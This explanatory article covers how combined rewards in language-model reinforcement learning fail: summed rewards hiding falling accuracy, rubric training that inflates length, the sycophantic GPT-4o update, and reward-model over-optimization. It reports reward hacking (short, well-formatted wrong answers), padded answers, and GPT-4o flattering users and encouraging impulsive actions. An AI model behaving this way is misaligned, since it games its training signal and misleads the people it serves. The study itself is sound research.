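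The proposed remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. A model trained with TAG also answered the remainder problem correctly, with a shorter derivation. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model got at least one of four attempts right 58% of the time when trained with TAG, compared with 22% when trained with the plain sum. Its responses with TAG were 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. Like the plain sum, methods that normalized each reward or imposed constraints lost correctness in most settings.

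TAG briefly trains the policy on each reward alone, then gives priority to the one that changes the policy least. In every experiment, that reward was correctness. The method could prioritize the wrong reward elsewhere, because a reward that hardly varies also changes the policy very little.

A rising total reward can hide a fall in one of its parts. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the summed reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The table gives average scores on three benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. DRBO and AMRP adjust the weights during training. This version of DRBO bases them on recent changes in each reward, while AMRP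 gives more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

DRBO beat fixed weights on all three scores, so nearly 14 points of the lost accuracy were avoidable. AMRP raised accuracy above the untrained model's but scored about 25 points lower than fixed weights on both format and length, so it may have only reached a different point on the Pareto front. Equal weights didn't always do harm, since they raised average accuracy on DeepSeek-Math-7B from 8.5 to 15.9.

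### Rubrics that mostly reward adding content

A rubric can contain the same imbalance even though it looks like a single reward. In rubric-based training, an AI grader checks each response against the prompt's list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the response meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical questions.

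Among 12,956 criteria, those for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. The table compares the model before and after training with a strong grader. Three frontier models gave the ratings, from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubrics.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
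| Criteria met for including content | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Criteria met for avoiding faults | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Completeness rating | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness rating | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness rating | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall rating | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges with the rubric and judges without it both reached a majority verdict on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

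Longer answers tend to meet more of the criteria for including content, so these criteria can act like the three correlated rewards in the earlier example. If nine of them have pairwise correlations of 0.3 and a tenth criterion, for accuracy, is uncorrelated with them, accuracy gets about 3% of the signal instead of 10%.

The lower rating for factual correctness doesn't mean that individual claims became less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts at eight points in training. Answers that met more criteria for including content tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01).

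The rating scale also counts errors: an answer with one or two wrong claims gets a 5, and one with three or four gets a 3. If 5% of claims are wrong and an answer grows from 20 claims to 55, the expected number of errors rises from one to nearly three. The rating would fall, and readers would see more false statements, even though each claim is as reliable as before.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish what caused the decline. They ran each setting only once and suggest testing the explanation by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same model's factual rating fell half as much, from 4.78 to 4.36. The model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the greater weight they give to avoiding faults can't explain the smaller decline.

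### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

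OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

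Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose candor, which no reward measures directly, has a covariance of +0.3 with the primary reward and −0.2 with each of two new rewards. Adding either new reward alone leaves candor with a covariance of +0.1 with the total, so it still rises, but adding both makes the covariance −0.1, and candor falls. Testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

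OpenAI's account doesn't show that this is what happened. The company calls it an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It gives no reward weights or correlations, and no results from removing one change at a time. Memory and fresher data aren't rewards, so some of the effect may be unrelated to how rewards combine.

OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The case therefore supports measuring each important quality in the combined model more strongly than it supports any particular account of how the rewards conflicted.

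### Over-optimizing several reward models

Rewards can also interact through their errors. Over-optimization occurs when a policy keeps raising a reward model's score after the responses have stopped improving. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a study of this problem in which Leo Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and found that over-optimization persisted, although larger reward models and more data helped.

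Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues extended the question to combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for true quality.

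Training on either reward alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. A surface fitted to predict quality from both rewards peaked at a different pair of scores from those at which quality began to fall when training on each reward alone.

Correlation between rewards can shift the point at which quality peaks. Suppose that quality is 2x − x² + 2y − y², where x and y are the two rewards and both start at 0. The best values are x = 1 and y = 1. If training on x alone also raises y by half as much, quality peaks at x = 1.2. If it instead lowers y by half as much, quality peaks at x = 0.4. A developer who had studied x by itself would stop at x = 1, which is too early in the first case and too late in the second.

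Moskovitz and colleagues used the peak of the surface to set targets for both rewards. Their best method adjusted the weights during training to bring each reward to its target and keep it there. This produced better quality than using targets from the separate turning points. They conclude that correlation between rewards strongly influences where over-optimization begins. The experiments support setting the targets jointly, but they used only one pair of rewards and never varied the correlation, so they don't isolate the effect of correlation.

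Reward model ensembles combine several models that score the same quality, which reduces the effect of any single model's mistakes. But Li and colleagues note that the models can share systematic errors. Averaging the scores of five equally noisy reward models cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5.

More recent work has found failures that don't require a faulty reward model. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the policy could lose accuracy even when the checks for accuracy, format and length all worked as intended, because short, well-formatted wrong answers still earned enough of the summed reward.

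### Compromising when there is no conflict

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and sacrifice one reward to protect another when the two don't conflict. In the earlier example, greeting the user and being short are independent choices, and one policy trained on both can average about 0.89 on each with a KL budget of 0.69. A developer who assumes that they conflict might train a separate policy for each reward and alternate between the two, which would average only 0.75 on each with the same budget.

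Filtering out rollouts whose rewards conflict can be just as wasteful. With five independent rewards, each equally likely to give a positive or negative advantage, a filter that requires all five signs to match would discard about 94% of rollouts.

Holding back a reward can also hurt quality. When Moskovitz and colleagues set both targets 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but leveled off at a lower value.

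Even when two rewards do conflict during training, a developer can give up more than necessary. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO lowered DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 55.4% to 53.1% while making nearly all its responses short enough. Reducing the weight on length to three quarters or half had little effect on how often responses were too long. When the researchers instead gave the length reward only to correct answers, accuracy rose to 57.7%, and the share of responses over the limit fell from 85.6% before training to 12.3%. The model therefore improved on both goals, although its responses exceeded the limit more often than with the ordinary length reward.

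This kind of conditional reward helps when the model would otherwise pursue the easier goal at the expense of the harder one. If the goals are independent, it can slow learning for no benefit. For example, if a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 44% chance of containing no correct answer. If the format reward depends on correctness, the model would learn nothing about format from such a group.

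Liu and colleagues' programming experiments show that a model can improve on an added reward while losing little on the others. They first trained a model to pass tests and keep its responses short, then added a reward for code that runs without errors. With GRPO, the share of programs with errors fell on all four benchmarks. The pass rate rose on three and fell by 0.7 points on the fourth, but more responses exceeded the length limit on three. With GDPO, errors also fell on all four, and the pass rate dropped by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. The smallest drop was on CodeContests, where the pass rate went from 65.8% to 65.6% while the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%.
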